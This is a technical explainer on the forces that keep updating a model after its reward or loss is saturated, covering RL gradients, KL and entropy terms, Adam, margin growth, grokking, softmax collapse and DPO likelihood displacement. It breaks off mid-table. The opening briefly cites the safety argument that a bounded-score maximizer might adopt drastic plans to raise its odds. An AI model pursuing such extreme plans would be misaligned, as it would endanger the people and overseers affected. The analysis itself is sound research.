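# What training still pushes on after the reward is maxed out

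## What it means for a reward to saturate, and what can still move the weights

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, and a program or a second network gives each answer a numerical score called the reward. The training software then adjusts the model's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring answers more likely. Many rewards have a maximum. For example, a program that checks maths answers typically returns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A capable model earns the maximum reward on much of its training data. Training often continues anyway, and the weights may then stop changing, keep moving in the same direction, or start moving for reasons unrelated to the task.

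An old argument in AI safety holds that an ideal maximizer of a bounded score could still go to extremes, because a more drastic plan might raise its chance of a full score from 99.9% to 99.99%. Researchers disagree about whether networks trained on bounded rewards end up anything like that ideal maximizer. We can study one part of this dispute through calculation and experiment, namely which forces still act on the weights of a model that already earns full reward.

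### A model that answers one arithmetic question

Take a model that answers "What is 17 × 6?", and suppose it only ever writes 102, which is right, or 112, which is wrong. The model computes a raw score, or logit, for each answer. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. Seen as a probability distribution over answers, the model is a policy. With two answers only the gap between the scores matters, so a single logit z will do: it equals the log of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of 102. A policy with p = 0.9 has z ≈ 2.2. (A real language model repeats this for every token, or word fragment, that it writes.)

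Gradient descent lowers a loss, a number that is smaller when the model does better. The gradient measures how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and the software moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate scales the step. In reinforcement learning, the basic loss is minus the expected reward, which for this question is p.

The software estimates that gradient from a few sampled answers, or rollouts. In the standard formula, which *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) sets out, each rollout pushes on its own log-probability with a weight of R − b, its reward minus a baseline. That weight is the advantage. If the baseline is the average reward, 0.9, then 102 has an advantage of 0.1 and 112 has one of −0.9. Raising z a little raises the log-probability of 102 at a rate of 0.1 and lowers that of 112 at a rate of 0.9. The average push on z is therefore

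0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.9) × (−0.9) = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09,

which is p(1 − p). Nine tenths of it comes from the rare wrong answer. The push is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999, and it is never exactly zero while z is finite. The reward has a ceiling here, but the logit does not.

Policy entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. With two possible answers, it is 0.69 at even odds, 0.33 at p = 0.9, and zero when one answer has all the probability. The KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from a fixed reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. If the policy gives 102 a probability of 0.9 and the reference gives it 0.6, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23, and the penalty is that number times a coefficient β.

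### Three things that go by the name of saturation

People who call a reward saturated may mean that it has an upper bound, that every sampled answer reaches the bound, or that the reward curve has gone flat. The scoring rule sets the bound before training starts. Whether every sampled answer reaches it depends on the policy and the prompt, while flatness describes the reward over a whole run.

*Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a group of rollouts as reward-saturated when all of them receive the same maximum reward, which is the strict sense of reward saturation. A plateau is a flat reward curve at any level. Saturation requires a bounded reward, since an unlimited score has no maximum, but otherwise a bound, saturation and a plateau can easily occur without one another.

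A reward can have an upper bound without being saturated. The checker for 17 × 6 never gives a reward above 1, even when the model is right 30% of the time and improving fast.

Individual prompts can saturate while the dataset as a whole still has plenty of room for improvement. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026), Kim, Shrestha and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each of 7,500 competition maths problems from a small reasoning model. Overall accuracy was 82.6%. The model got all 128 answers right on 2,455 problems and at most 120 right on 2,898 others. Training on the whole set could still raise average accuracy through those 2,898 problems, even though about a third of the set was already at the ceiling.

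Yang and colleagues define saturation as a perfect sample, while Kim and colleagues also use a looser definition, accuracy close to 1. Both are worth keeping in mind because a perfect sample is weak evidence of a perfect policy. If the model gets 17 × 6 right 95% of the time, all the rollouts will be right in 66% of groups of eight. At 99% accuracy, even 128 rollouts will all be right 28% of the time.

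Finally, the reward curve can flatten far below its maximum. If the model always solves 40 of 100 prompts and never solves the other 60, its average reward is 0.40 out of a possible 1. Within each group of rollouts the rewards are identical, so every advantage is zero, the reward does not push on the weights, and the average stays at 0.40.

Real datasets contain such prompts. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) describes 147 training problems that the student model failed in all 64 attempts. Partial solutions from a stronger teacher made them learnable, and training on 128 of them matched or beat ordinary training on the full corpus of 2,000 problems. So the reward curve can be flat even when the dataset still contains much that the model could learn from. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that, across training checkpoints, the share of problems with no correct rollout has a strong negative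 correlation with relative performance (r = −0.86). This is consistent with the same point, though the correlation doesn't show which causes which.

In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved that the length of the expected reward gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the reward's standard deviation raised to the power 2/3. The constant grows with the length of the answer and with how sensitive the logits are to the weights. The average reward does not appear in the bound. For a right-or-wrong reward, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy, so it is about 0.1 at both 99% and 1% accuracy. In three of the seven text-generation datasets they examined, Razin and colleagues found many prompts whose rewards had a low average and almost no spread.

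A plateau also doesn't have to last. Suppose the model solves a prompt once in a thousand tries. A group of eight attempts contains a success about 0.8% of the time, so on average training must visit the prompt about 125 times to get one. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes this pattern in language models, which earn no reward on hard prompts for many steps and then abruptly start solving them.

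Sometimes the reward itself is the problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which an agent learned to answer questions by searching and was rewarded only for a correct final answer. Its reward rose, levelled off around step 2000, and stayed below that of a smaller published agent it was meant to beat. The paper attributes the plateau partly to training having finished sharpening skills the model already had, and partly to too little gradient signal. This is an after-the-fact explanation of one run, but it shows how hard it is to tell from a flat reward curve why it is flat.

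### The update as a sum

The reward is only one of the things that move the weights. A typical training step has five parts:

change in weights = reward term + entropy bonus + KL penalty + weight decay + optimizer memory

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) write the first three as a single loss. The coefficient is 0.001 on the KL penalty and −0.001 on entropy, so higher entropy lowers the loss. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Optimizer memory is the running average of past gradients that most training software uses instead of the latest gradient alone.

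The first three parts have exact formulas in the running example. The figures below are calculated assuming p = 0.9, a reference probability of 0.6, and coefficients of the size that Wang and colleagues use.

| Part | Direction | Average push on z | When all sampled answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward term | towards the right answer | p(1 − p) = +0.09 | zero, if the baseline is the group's mean reward |
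| Entropy bonus | towards even odds | −0.001 × z × p(1 − p) ≈ −0.0002 | still acts |
| KL penalty | towards the reference policy | −0.001 × (z − z_ref) × p(1 − p) ≈ −0.00016 | still acts |
| Weight decay | every weight towards zero | depends on the network | still acts |
| Optimizer memory | along recent updates | depends on the run | fades over tens of steps |

On average, the reward term far outweighs the small terms, and this remains true as p rises because the factor p(1 − p) shrinks all three pushes together. But the average hides large differences between steps. At p = 0.999, about 99.2% of groups of eight contain no mistake, so the reward term is zero and only the small terms act, pulling z gently down. The remaining 0.8% contain at least one mistake, and there the reward term pushes z up hard.

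*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 maths problems that a small model had either solved in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. The advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the update. The set includes both kinds of problem, so the result does not isolate the effect of a maxed-out reward. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* that groups with zero advantage add nothing to the reward term but can still contribute to the KL and entropy terms. This increases the relative weight of those terms, which might destabilise training, so their recipe discards such groups.

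How fast a leftover term moves the weights depends heavily on the optimizer. Most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient (m) and one of the squared gradient (v), and takes a step proportional to m/(√v + ε), where the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero (*Navigating LLM Valley*, 2026).

The average m carries past gradients into later updates. With the common setting, each new gradient counts for a tenth of m and the old average for nine tenths. If all gradients became zero, 35% of the old m would remain after ten steps and 12% after twenty. *ANCORA* (Yang, 2026) suggests that this carry-over does harm when informative groups are rare, because one noisy group keeps moving the weights through the empty groups that follow. The paper presents this mechanism as plausible but unproven, and its evidence comes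 from single runs of one three-billion-parameter model.

Because Adam divides by √v, it scales each weight's step relative to the size of that weight's recent gradients. A steady gradient of 0.0002 therefore eventually produces nearly the same step as a steady gradient of 0.09, provided it keeps its sign and stays well above ε. So a leftover term some 450 times weaker than the reward term is not 450 times slower once the reward term is gone. But Razin and colleagues point out that Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a few saturated prompts among many unsaturated ones still contribute next to nothing.

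The rescaling does not affect weight decay in AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) introduced in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*. AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step that ignores the size of the gradients. This shrinkage can be tiny. Wang and colleagues use a decay coefficient of 0.01 and a learning rate of one millionth. In software that multiplies the two, as PyTorch does, each update shrinks the weights by one part in a hundred million. If nothing else acted on the weights, a run of 2,000 steps with eight updates per step would shrink them by about 0.016% in total.

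Apart from the reward term, every part of the sum is optional. *Do We Need Adam?* reports that plain gradient descent, which keeps no memory of past gradients, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model without losing accuracy. He et al. dropped the KL penalty because it held back later gains, and kept an entropy bonus whose strength adjusts during training. By contrast, *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes a recipe for trillion-parameter models, reports that without the KL penalty, entropy collapsed and the reward eventually crashed. These two KL results need not conflict, because the projects differ in scale, starting model and how closely the sampled answers track the current policy. But how the weights move once the reward is maxed out depends on the training recipe.

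## Cross-entropy on data already classified correctly

Researchers understand the leftover pressure best in supervised classification, where every training example comes with its right answer and training involves no reward or sampled answers. The network gives each possible label a probability, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p, where p is the probability of the right label. With two labels this is the logistic loss, which is also used in training on preference pairs. An example counts as correct when the right label has the highest probability. With two labels, p = 0.6 on every example means zero training error, but the loss is still 0.51 per example, so gradient descent keeps updating the network.

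Take 17 × 6 again, this time with 102 as the label. In terms of the logit z, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)), and the push on z is

1 − p = 1/(1 + e^z).

The push is 0.1 at p = 0.9 and 0.001 at p = 0.999, and it stays above zero for every finite z. The push from the expected reward was p(1 − p), which is almost the same when p is close to 1.

To see how far z gets, suppose gradient descent acts on z directly in very small steps, and let t be the number of steps times the learning rate. Then dz/dt = 1/(1 + e^z). Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^z and integrating from z = 0 at t = 0 gives

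z + e^z = t + 1.

For large t, the exponential term is much larger than the z term, so z ≈ ln t. The logit is about 6.9 at t = 1,000 and 13.8 at t = 1,000,000, so a thousand times as much training only doubles it. The probability of the wrong answer falls roughly as 1/t, from one in a thousand to one in a million.

### Many examples that share the same weights

In a linear classifier, the score of an example is a weighted sum of its inputs, and the sign of the score decides the label. Doubling every weight doubles every score but changes no label, so the direction of the weight vector w determines the labels and its length affects only the confidence. Many directions may classify every training example correctly. The maximum-margin separator is the one whose boundary is farthest from the nearest example.

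Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent ends up in exactly this direction, although the loss contains no term that asks for it. Their theorem requires a linear classifier, training data that some direction separates perfectly, a small enough fixed learning rate, and a smooth, strictly decreasing loss whose slope dies off exponentially. The logistic loss qualifies. The starting weights don't matter. After t steps,

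w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where ŵ points along the maximum-margin separator and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The length of w therefore grows without limit while its direction settles down.

Each correctly classified example pushes on the weight vector w with a force of about e^(−score). Suppose one example scores 1 and another scores 2 when w has length 1. The one nearer the boundary pushes e ≈ 2.7 times as hard. Once w has grown to length 10 in the same direction, the scores are 10 and 20, and the ratio is e^10 ≈ 22,000. Nearly all of the update now comes from the examples closest to the boundary, so training keeps moving the boundary away from them.

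The direction of the weight vector converges very slowly. After t training steps, the loss has fallen as 1/t, but the gap between the current direction and the final one has shrunk only as 1/ln t. The gap at step 1,000 doesn't halve until about step 1,000,000, when the loss is a thousandth of what it was. The boundary can therefore still be moving when the loss looks negligible.

The final direction also depends on the optimizer. In simulations by Soudry and colleagues, momentum didn't change it, but Adam did. On a small two-dimensional dataset, Adam reached zero training error but still hadn't converged to the maximum-margin direction after two million epochs (passes through the data). Most language-model training uses Adam, so the theorem is only a rough guide to it.

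### A long run on images

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, for 4,000 epochs without weight decay. The norm in the table is the length of the last layer's weight vector.

| Epoch | Weight norm | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
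| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The norm grows roughly as the logarithm of training time, as in the linear theory. Accuracy improves very little after the training error reaches zero. Between epochs 2,000 and 4,000, the validation error falls by 0.02 percentage points, or two images in 10,000, which could easily be chance in a single run. Most of the improvement comes earlier, while the network is still misclassifying some training images.

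Validation loss, by contrast, more than doubles while the error falls. Soudry and colleagues attribute this to the images that the network still misclassifies. As the weights grow, the network becomes more confident in all its predictions, including the wrong ones, and cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

Suppose a two-label classifier gets 91% of new examples right with a score of 1 and 9% wrong with a score of −1. Its average loss is 0.91 × 0.313 + 0.09 × 1.313 ≈ 0.40. Multiplying all the weights by ten changes none of its answers, but the loss on each right answer drops almost to zero, the loss on each wrong one rises to 10, and the average rises to 0.90.

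Calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, has worsened. When a well-calibrated classifier makes predictions with 90% confidence, about 90% of them are right. If almost all the validation loss at epoch 4,000 came from the 8.9% of images that the network got wrong, their average loss would be 1.18/0.089 ≈ 13, which corresponds to a probability of about two in a million for the right label.

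"Growing margins" can refer to two different changes. Moving the boundary further from the training examples can improve accuracy, because a new example can then differ more from them before it is misclassified. Lengthening the weight vector only makes the model more confident. Both changes lower the cross-entropy loss, and the weight vector keeps getting longer even after its direction has stopped changing.

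### Losses that stop pushing

The endless growth comes from the shape of the loss. Squared error gives each score a finite target, such as 1, and pushes the score back if it overshoots. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), has zero gradient on any example whose margin has reached 1. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2019) points out that gradient descent on the hinge loss typically stops at a finite solution that depends on where training started. This solution generally isn't the maximum-margin separator. Support vector machines use the same loss, but they combine it with a penalty on large weights.

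A loss can also push forever without reaching the maximum margin. Nacson and colleagues proved that gradient descent doesn't converge to it when the loss falls off only as a power of the margin. In the linear case, if an example with margin m pushes with strength m^(−3), then an example with margin 1 pushes 2³ = 8 times as hard as one with margin 2, and the ratio is still 8 at margins of 10 and 20. The more distant examples therefore never lose their influence, and they keep the boundary away from where the nearest ones would put it.

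| Loss | Push on a margin m | Margin at t = 1,000 | Margin at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1/(1 + e^m) | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Squared error, target 1 | 2(1 − m) | 1 | 1 |
| Hinge | 1 below m = 1, then 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Power-law tail | m^(−3) for large m | about 8 | about 45 |

These figures are for a single example and very small steps. The power-law row follows from dm/dt = m^(−3), which gives m ≈ (4t)^(1/4).

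Among the losses that Nacson and colleagues analysed, those with exponential tails approach the maximum margin fastest at a fixed learning rate. For a linear model with exponential loss, they also showed that dividing each step by the size of the gradient shrinks the remaining margin gap as ln t/√t instead of 1/ln t. The slow convergence at a fixed learning rate therefore comes from the vanishing gradient, and an optimizer that compensates for it can get much closer to the maximum margin in the same number of steps.

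### Deep networks

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the theory to networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L. Ordinary fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. The result concerns the normalized margin, which is the smallest margin on the training set divided by the L-th power of the weight norm. Once the training loss falls below a threshold that guarantees perfect training accuracy, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases.

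The weight norm grows as (ln t)^(1/L), which is very slow for a deep network. With ten layers, the norm grows by only about 7%, a factor of 2^(1/10), between t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000. But the output depends on the tenth power of the norm, so the margins still double. Someone tracking only the weight norm could easily think training had finished.

The guarantee about where training ends up is weaker than in the linear case. Lyu and Li proved convergence only towards directions that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum margin (the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions), and a deep network can have many such directions with different margins. They also trained convolutional networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for 10,000 epochs. With a constant learning rate, the normalized margin rose slowly to about 0.00018. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, it reached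 about 0.0012, and the networks tolerated noticeably larger disturbances to both training and test images. Networks with bias terms behaved the same way, although the proof doesn't cover them.

Late training also rearranges what the network computes. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers well past the point of zero training error, on seven datasets with three families of architecture. They looked at the features, meaning the numbers that the last layer receives as input, and found four changes that they call neural collapse:

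- The features of all training images in a class shrink towards a single point, the class mean.
- The class means spread out symmetrically around their common centre, at equal distances from it and at equal angles to one another. For ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees.
- The last layer's weight vectors line up with the class means.
- The network's decision comes down to picking the class with the nearest mean.

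Test accuracy and resistance to adversarial perturbations improved during the same period. But these runs used weight decay and lowered the learning rate during training, so they don't isolate the effect of the leftover cross-entropy gradient. The later *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports several settings in which more collapse on the training set coincided with worse test performance, both on the original task and when the network was reused for another. Increasing collapse shows that training is still changing the network, but doesn't guarantee that the network is improving.

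### Grokking and the limits of the softmax

In grokking, a network first memorizes its training set and only much later, often suddenly, starts to get unseen examples right. It's a striking case of useful change after training accuracy reaches 100%. The standard examples are small networks that learn arithmetic with remainders, such as adding two numbers modulo 113 after training on 40% of all pairs.

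In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that after a network has memorized its training data but before it generalizes, the updates line up closely with the weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layer. Most of each update therefore scales up the logits without changing any answer. When they kept only the part of the gradient at right angles to the weights, the long delay before generalization disappeared. A small transformer trained on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 iterations. This is good evidence, at least on these tasks, that the push toward higher confidence had been crowding out the useful part of the update.

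Unless something limits their growth, the logits eventually become large enough for rounding errors to matter. A 32-bit floating-point number near 1 has a resolution of about one part in ten million. When the combined probability of the wrong answers is smaller than that, the software rounds the probability of the right answer to exactly 1, and the gradient on its logit becomes exactly zero. Prieto and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse, and they found that progress on unseen examples stalled when it began. Higher precision delayed the stall. Setting the same gradients to zero by hand caused a very similar stall, which is evidence that the zero gradients caused the original one.

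*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) puts the threshold at a margin of about 5.5 in the 16-bit format bf16, 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic. In the one-example model above, z passes 5.5 at t ≈ 250 and 16.6 at t ≈ 16 million. So the push can vanish in standard software, although mathematically it never does.

Besides halting learning, the rounding error can make the loss spike. It sets the gradient on the right answer's logit to zero but leaves small gradients on the wrong answers' logits, so the gradients no longer sum to zero. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed that this imbalance can make the average feature vector and the average weight vector of the last layer reinforce each other and grow exponentially, whereas the theory without rounding predicts logarithmic growth. Meanwhile, Adam's running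 average of squared gradients decays towards zero. When an example slips back below the threshold, its gradient returns and Adam divides it by a tiny number. The resulting step is about 40 times larger than the ones before, and the loss jumps to the level of random guessing.

These spikes sometimes coincide with jumps in test accuracy, and Liu and colleagues suggest that they may help by moving the network into a better region. Barron and colleagues found that whether the spikes help depends on the set-up. In a network without weight decay or layer normalization (a step that rescales the features), one spike cut test accuracy on a modular arithmetic task from 61% to 23%. With a corrected softmax, the same network's accuracy rose smoothly to 85%.

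It is uncertain how much of this applies to large models. Barron and colleagues say that such extreme margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training. But when Liu and colleagues trained a 110-million-parameter language model, about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each step, or 3%, had a loss of exactly zero. Many of these tokens came from boilerplate such as "example.org". Computing the loss in 64-bit arithmetic didn't stop the logits from growing. After 100,000 steps the mean logit was 498, compared with 183 in 32-bit. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the uneven frequency of words, a separate cause of logit growth.

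### What holds the margin back

Weight decay stops the margin from growing indefinitely. If we add a pull of λz towards zero to the one-example model, the margin z stops growing where 1/(1 + e^z) = λz. For λ = 0.001, that is at z ≈ 5.2, which corresponds to a probability of 99.5%. Making the pull ten times weaker raises the stopping point only to about 7.2.

With AdamW, the balance between the gradient and weight decay works differently, because Adam magnifies small gradients until they shrink to about the size of its constant ε. The gradient shrinks as e^(−m) when the margin m grows, so Barron and colleagues predicted that the margin would stop growing near m = ln(1/ε), or 18.4 for the usual ε of 10^(−8). They measured 17.9 on modular addition, and without weight decay the margins kept rising. Their decay coefficient was 1, a hundred times the value in the reinforcement learning recipe of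 Wang and colleagues, so large models may be far from this balance. Prieto and colleagues argue that weight decay brings on grokking because it cancels the push to scale up the weights, so that what remains of the gradient can change the answers.

Label smoothing lowers the target probability, for example from 1 to 0.95. The push on z is then 0.95 − p, which reaches zero at z = ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 and turns negative beyond that. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, label smoothing removed the spikes caused by rounding but introduced others, because the loss surface stays curved around a finite target, whereas plain cross-entropy flattens out.

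Early stopping restrains confidence only if it comes very early. Since z grows as ln t, halving the training time lowers the logit by only 0.69, and keeping z below 3 in the one-example model means stopping at t ≈ 22. Soudry and colleagues therefore advise against using validation loss to decide when to stop if accuracy is the goal. In their CIFAR-10 run, choosing by validation loss among the epochs in the table would have meant stopping at epoch 50, with an error of 12.4% instead of 8.9%. Someone who needs trustworthy probabilities might still prefer the earlier network, or keep the later one and divide all its logits by a constant greater than 1, which lowers the confidence without changing any answer.

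Long training also provably does no harm to the accuracy of linear classifiers if a single linear boundary separates all possible data, including examples the classifier has never seen. Under this assumption, *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data* (Shamir, 2020) shows that after T steps on m examples, the error rate on new data is at most about 1/(γ²T) + 1/(γ²m), up to constants and logarithmic factors, where γ is the margin by which some classifier separates the data. More steps shrink the first term and leave the second unchanged. The bound holds at every T, whereas a guarantee based only on convergence to the maximum-margin direction could require more than e^100 ≈ 10^43 steps for γ = 0.01. Mislabelled or truly ambiguous examples break the assumption.

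## Preference losses in reward models and direct preference optimization

Preference data contain many ambiguous examples of this kind, because people often disagree about which of two answers is better. To build a typical dataset, developers have a model write two answers to each prompt and ask a person, or another model, to mark the better one. They can train a reward model on these pairs and use its scores in reinforcement learning, or train the policy on the pairs directly. Both methods usually use the logistic loss, so training keeps pushing on a pair after the model has ranked it correctly.

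### Reward models and growing scores

The Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into a probability of preference. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, then

P(A is preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

The predicted chance that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring response an 88% chance, whether the scores are 2 and 0 or 102 and 100.

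Let d be the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one. The loss on the pair is −ln σ(d), so training pushes d up with strength 1 − σ(d), exactly as cross-entropy pushes up the logit in the 17 × 6 example. For a single pair, d keeps growing as the logarithm of training time.

Disagreement between raters stops this growth. Suppose ten people compare the same two answers and eight prefer the first. The average push on the gap is

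0.8 × (1 − σ(d)) − 0.2 × σ(d) = 0.8 − σ(d),

which reaches zero at d = ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. With only one label, the push is 1 − σ(d) and the best gap is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that this happens even when the true preference is only 80%, because a small sample can easily be unanimous. Three raters would all agree 52% of the time, and a single rater always does. According to Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, some public datasets have just two answers and one label per prompt.

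A reward model uses the same weights for all pairs, so the pairs it ranks wrongly can limit how large its scores grow. Suppose it ranks 90% of the training pairs correctly with a score gap of 1 and 10% wrongly with a gap of −1. Multiplying all the scores by ln 9 ≈ 2.2 gives the lowest loss of any multiplier. If 99% of the pairs are right, the best multiplier is ln 99 ≈ 4.6, and if all of them are right, a larger multiplier always lowers the loss. A reward model that has memorized its training labels can therefore keep lowering its loss by scaling up its scores, without changing any ranking.

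Inflated scores weaken the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, because the result depends on the score divided by the penalty coefficient β. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that, in practice, developers regularize reward models and leave them somewhat underfitted, which keeps the scores finite and the policy closer to its reference.

### From a score gap to a policy

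Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removes the separate reward model. The derivation starts from the policy that maximizes the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference. This policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β) and divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

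r = β ln(π/π_ref) + β ln Z,

where π is the policy's probability for the answer and π_ref is the reference's. Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss:

loss = −ln σ(βh), with h = ln(π(w)/π(l)) − ln(π_ref(w)/π_ref(l)).

Here w is the preferred answer and l is the rejected one. The quantity h is how far training has moved the log-odds between the two answers, and βh is the implicit reward gap. Each gradient step raises ln π(w) and lowers ln π(l), with a weight of β × σ(−βh).

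The table follows one pair with β = 0.1. The last column spreads the change in odds evenly over answers of 200 tokens.

| Implicit reward gap βh | Weight σ(−βh) | Odds of preferred to rejected, relative to the reference | Change per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | none |
| 2 | 0.119 | e^20 ≈ 5 × 10^8 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.0067 | e^50 ≈ 5 × 10^21 | 28% |
| 10 | 0.000045 | e^100 ≈ 3 × 10^43 | 65% |

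The weight at a gap of 10 is about 11,000 times smaller than at the start, but it isn't zero. This fading is useful, because the language model could degenerate when Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight and every pair kept pushing equally hard.

Training normally starts from the reference policy, where h is zero for every pair. The DPO loss depends on how much the odds have changed from that policy, so a model that already gives the preferred answer 99% probability and the rejected one 1% gets the same starting weight, 0.5, as a model with those probabilities reversed.

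This can move a policy away from a balance of answers that already matched human preferences. Suppose people prefer the first of two answers 80% of the time, and the reference gives the answers in a ratio of 80 to 20. With unlimited labels and β = 1, the DPO push reaches zero at h = ln 4. Training has then multiplied the original odds of 4 to 1 by 4, giving 16 to 1, so the policy gives the first answer 94% of the time. Hu and colleagues proved a general version of this under fairly mild assumptions, for a broad family of losses that includes DPO. If training with one of these losses brings the policy closer to human preferences on prompts where the reference was poor, it must also move the policy away from them on prompts where the reference already matched them. Whether 94% is worse than 80% depends on the goal, since some developers would want the more popular answer every time.

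### What β can and cannot do

When unlimited labels are split between two answers, training stops widening the gap between them at a finite size. With a single label, training keeps widening the gap, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed that the best policy gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, proved this for a whole dataset in which no answer appears in more than one pair and each answer has its own parameter. They conclude that β can limit how fast training approaches this extreme but can't change where it ends up.

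The one-pair model shows how large the difference in speed can be. Suppose the policy can give only these two answers, the reference gives each a probability of 50%, and gradient descent acts directly on the log-odds in very small steps. Then βh follows the same growth equation as the logit in the 17 × 6 example, but with t (the number of steps times the learning rate) replaced by β²t. For large t, h is therefore close to ln(β²t)/β.

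| β | Probability of the rejected answer at t = 1,000 | At t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.5 × 10^(−10) | 10^(−40) |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

The rejected answer's probability eventually goes to zero in all three rows, as predicted. But with β = 10, it would not fall to one in a million until t ≈ 10^58, so a large β can keep the policy close to the reference for any realistic length of training. Adam would weaken this protection because it magnifies small gradients.

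Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, DPO has no separate KL term that pulls the policy toward the reference at every step. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) describe DPO's KL constraint as holding only at the optimum, not during training. For a pair with one label, even that optimum is infinitely far from the reference, as measured by h.

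### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall while both probabilities shrink. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024) shows that multiplying both by the same number leaves the loss unchanged. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer 20%, the rejected one 10% and all other answers 70%. After training, the figures might be 5%, 0.05% and 94.95%. The loss is lower because the ratio has risen from 2:1 to 100:1, but the preferred answer is only a quarter as likely as it was. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement.

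DPO can make the preferred answer less likely because answers share weights in a real network. If each answer had its own independent logit, a small DPO step would raise the preferred answer's logit, lower the rejected one's by the same amount and leave the rest alone, which would always make the preferred answer more likely.

A language model computes a token's logit by multiplying a hidden vector, which depends on the prompt, with a vector that belongs to the token. Suppose the token vectors are (1, 1) for "No", (2, 1) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction of their difference, (−1, 0). One unit in this direction changes the logit of "No" by −1, that of "Never" by −2 and that of "Yes" by +2. The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened as intended, but "Yes" has gained the most. (Training changes the token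 vectors too, which this example leaves out.)

Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. Their prompts contained a statement and asked whether the model agreed, and the answers were one token long. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

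| Model | Training pair | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
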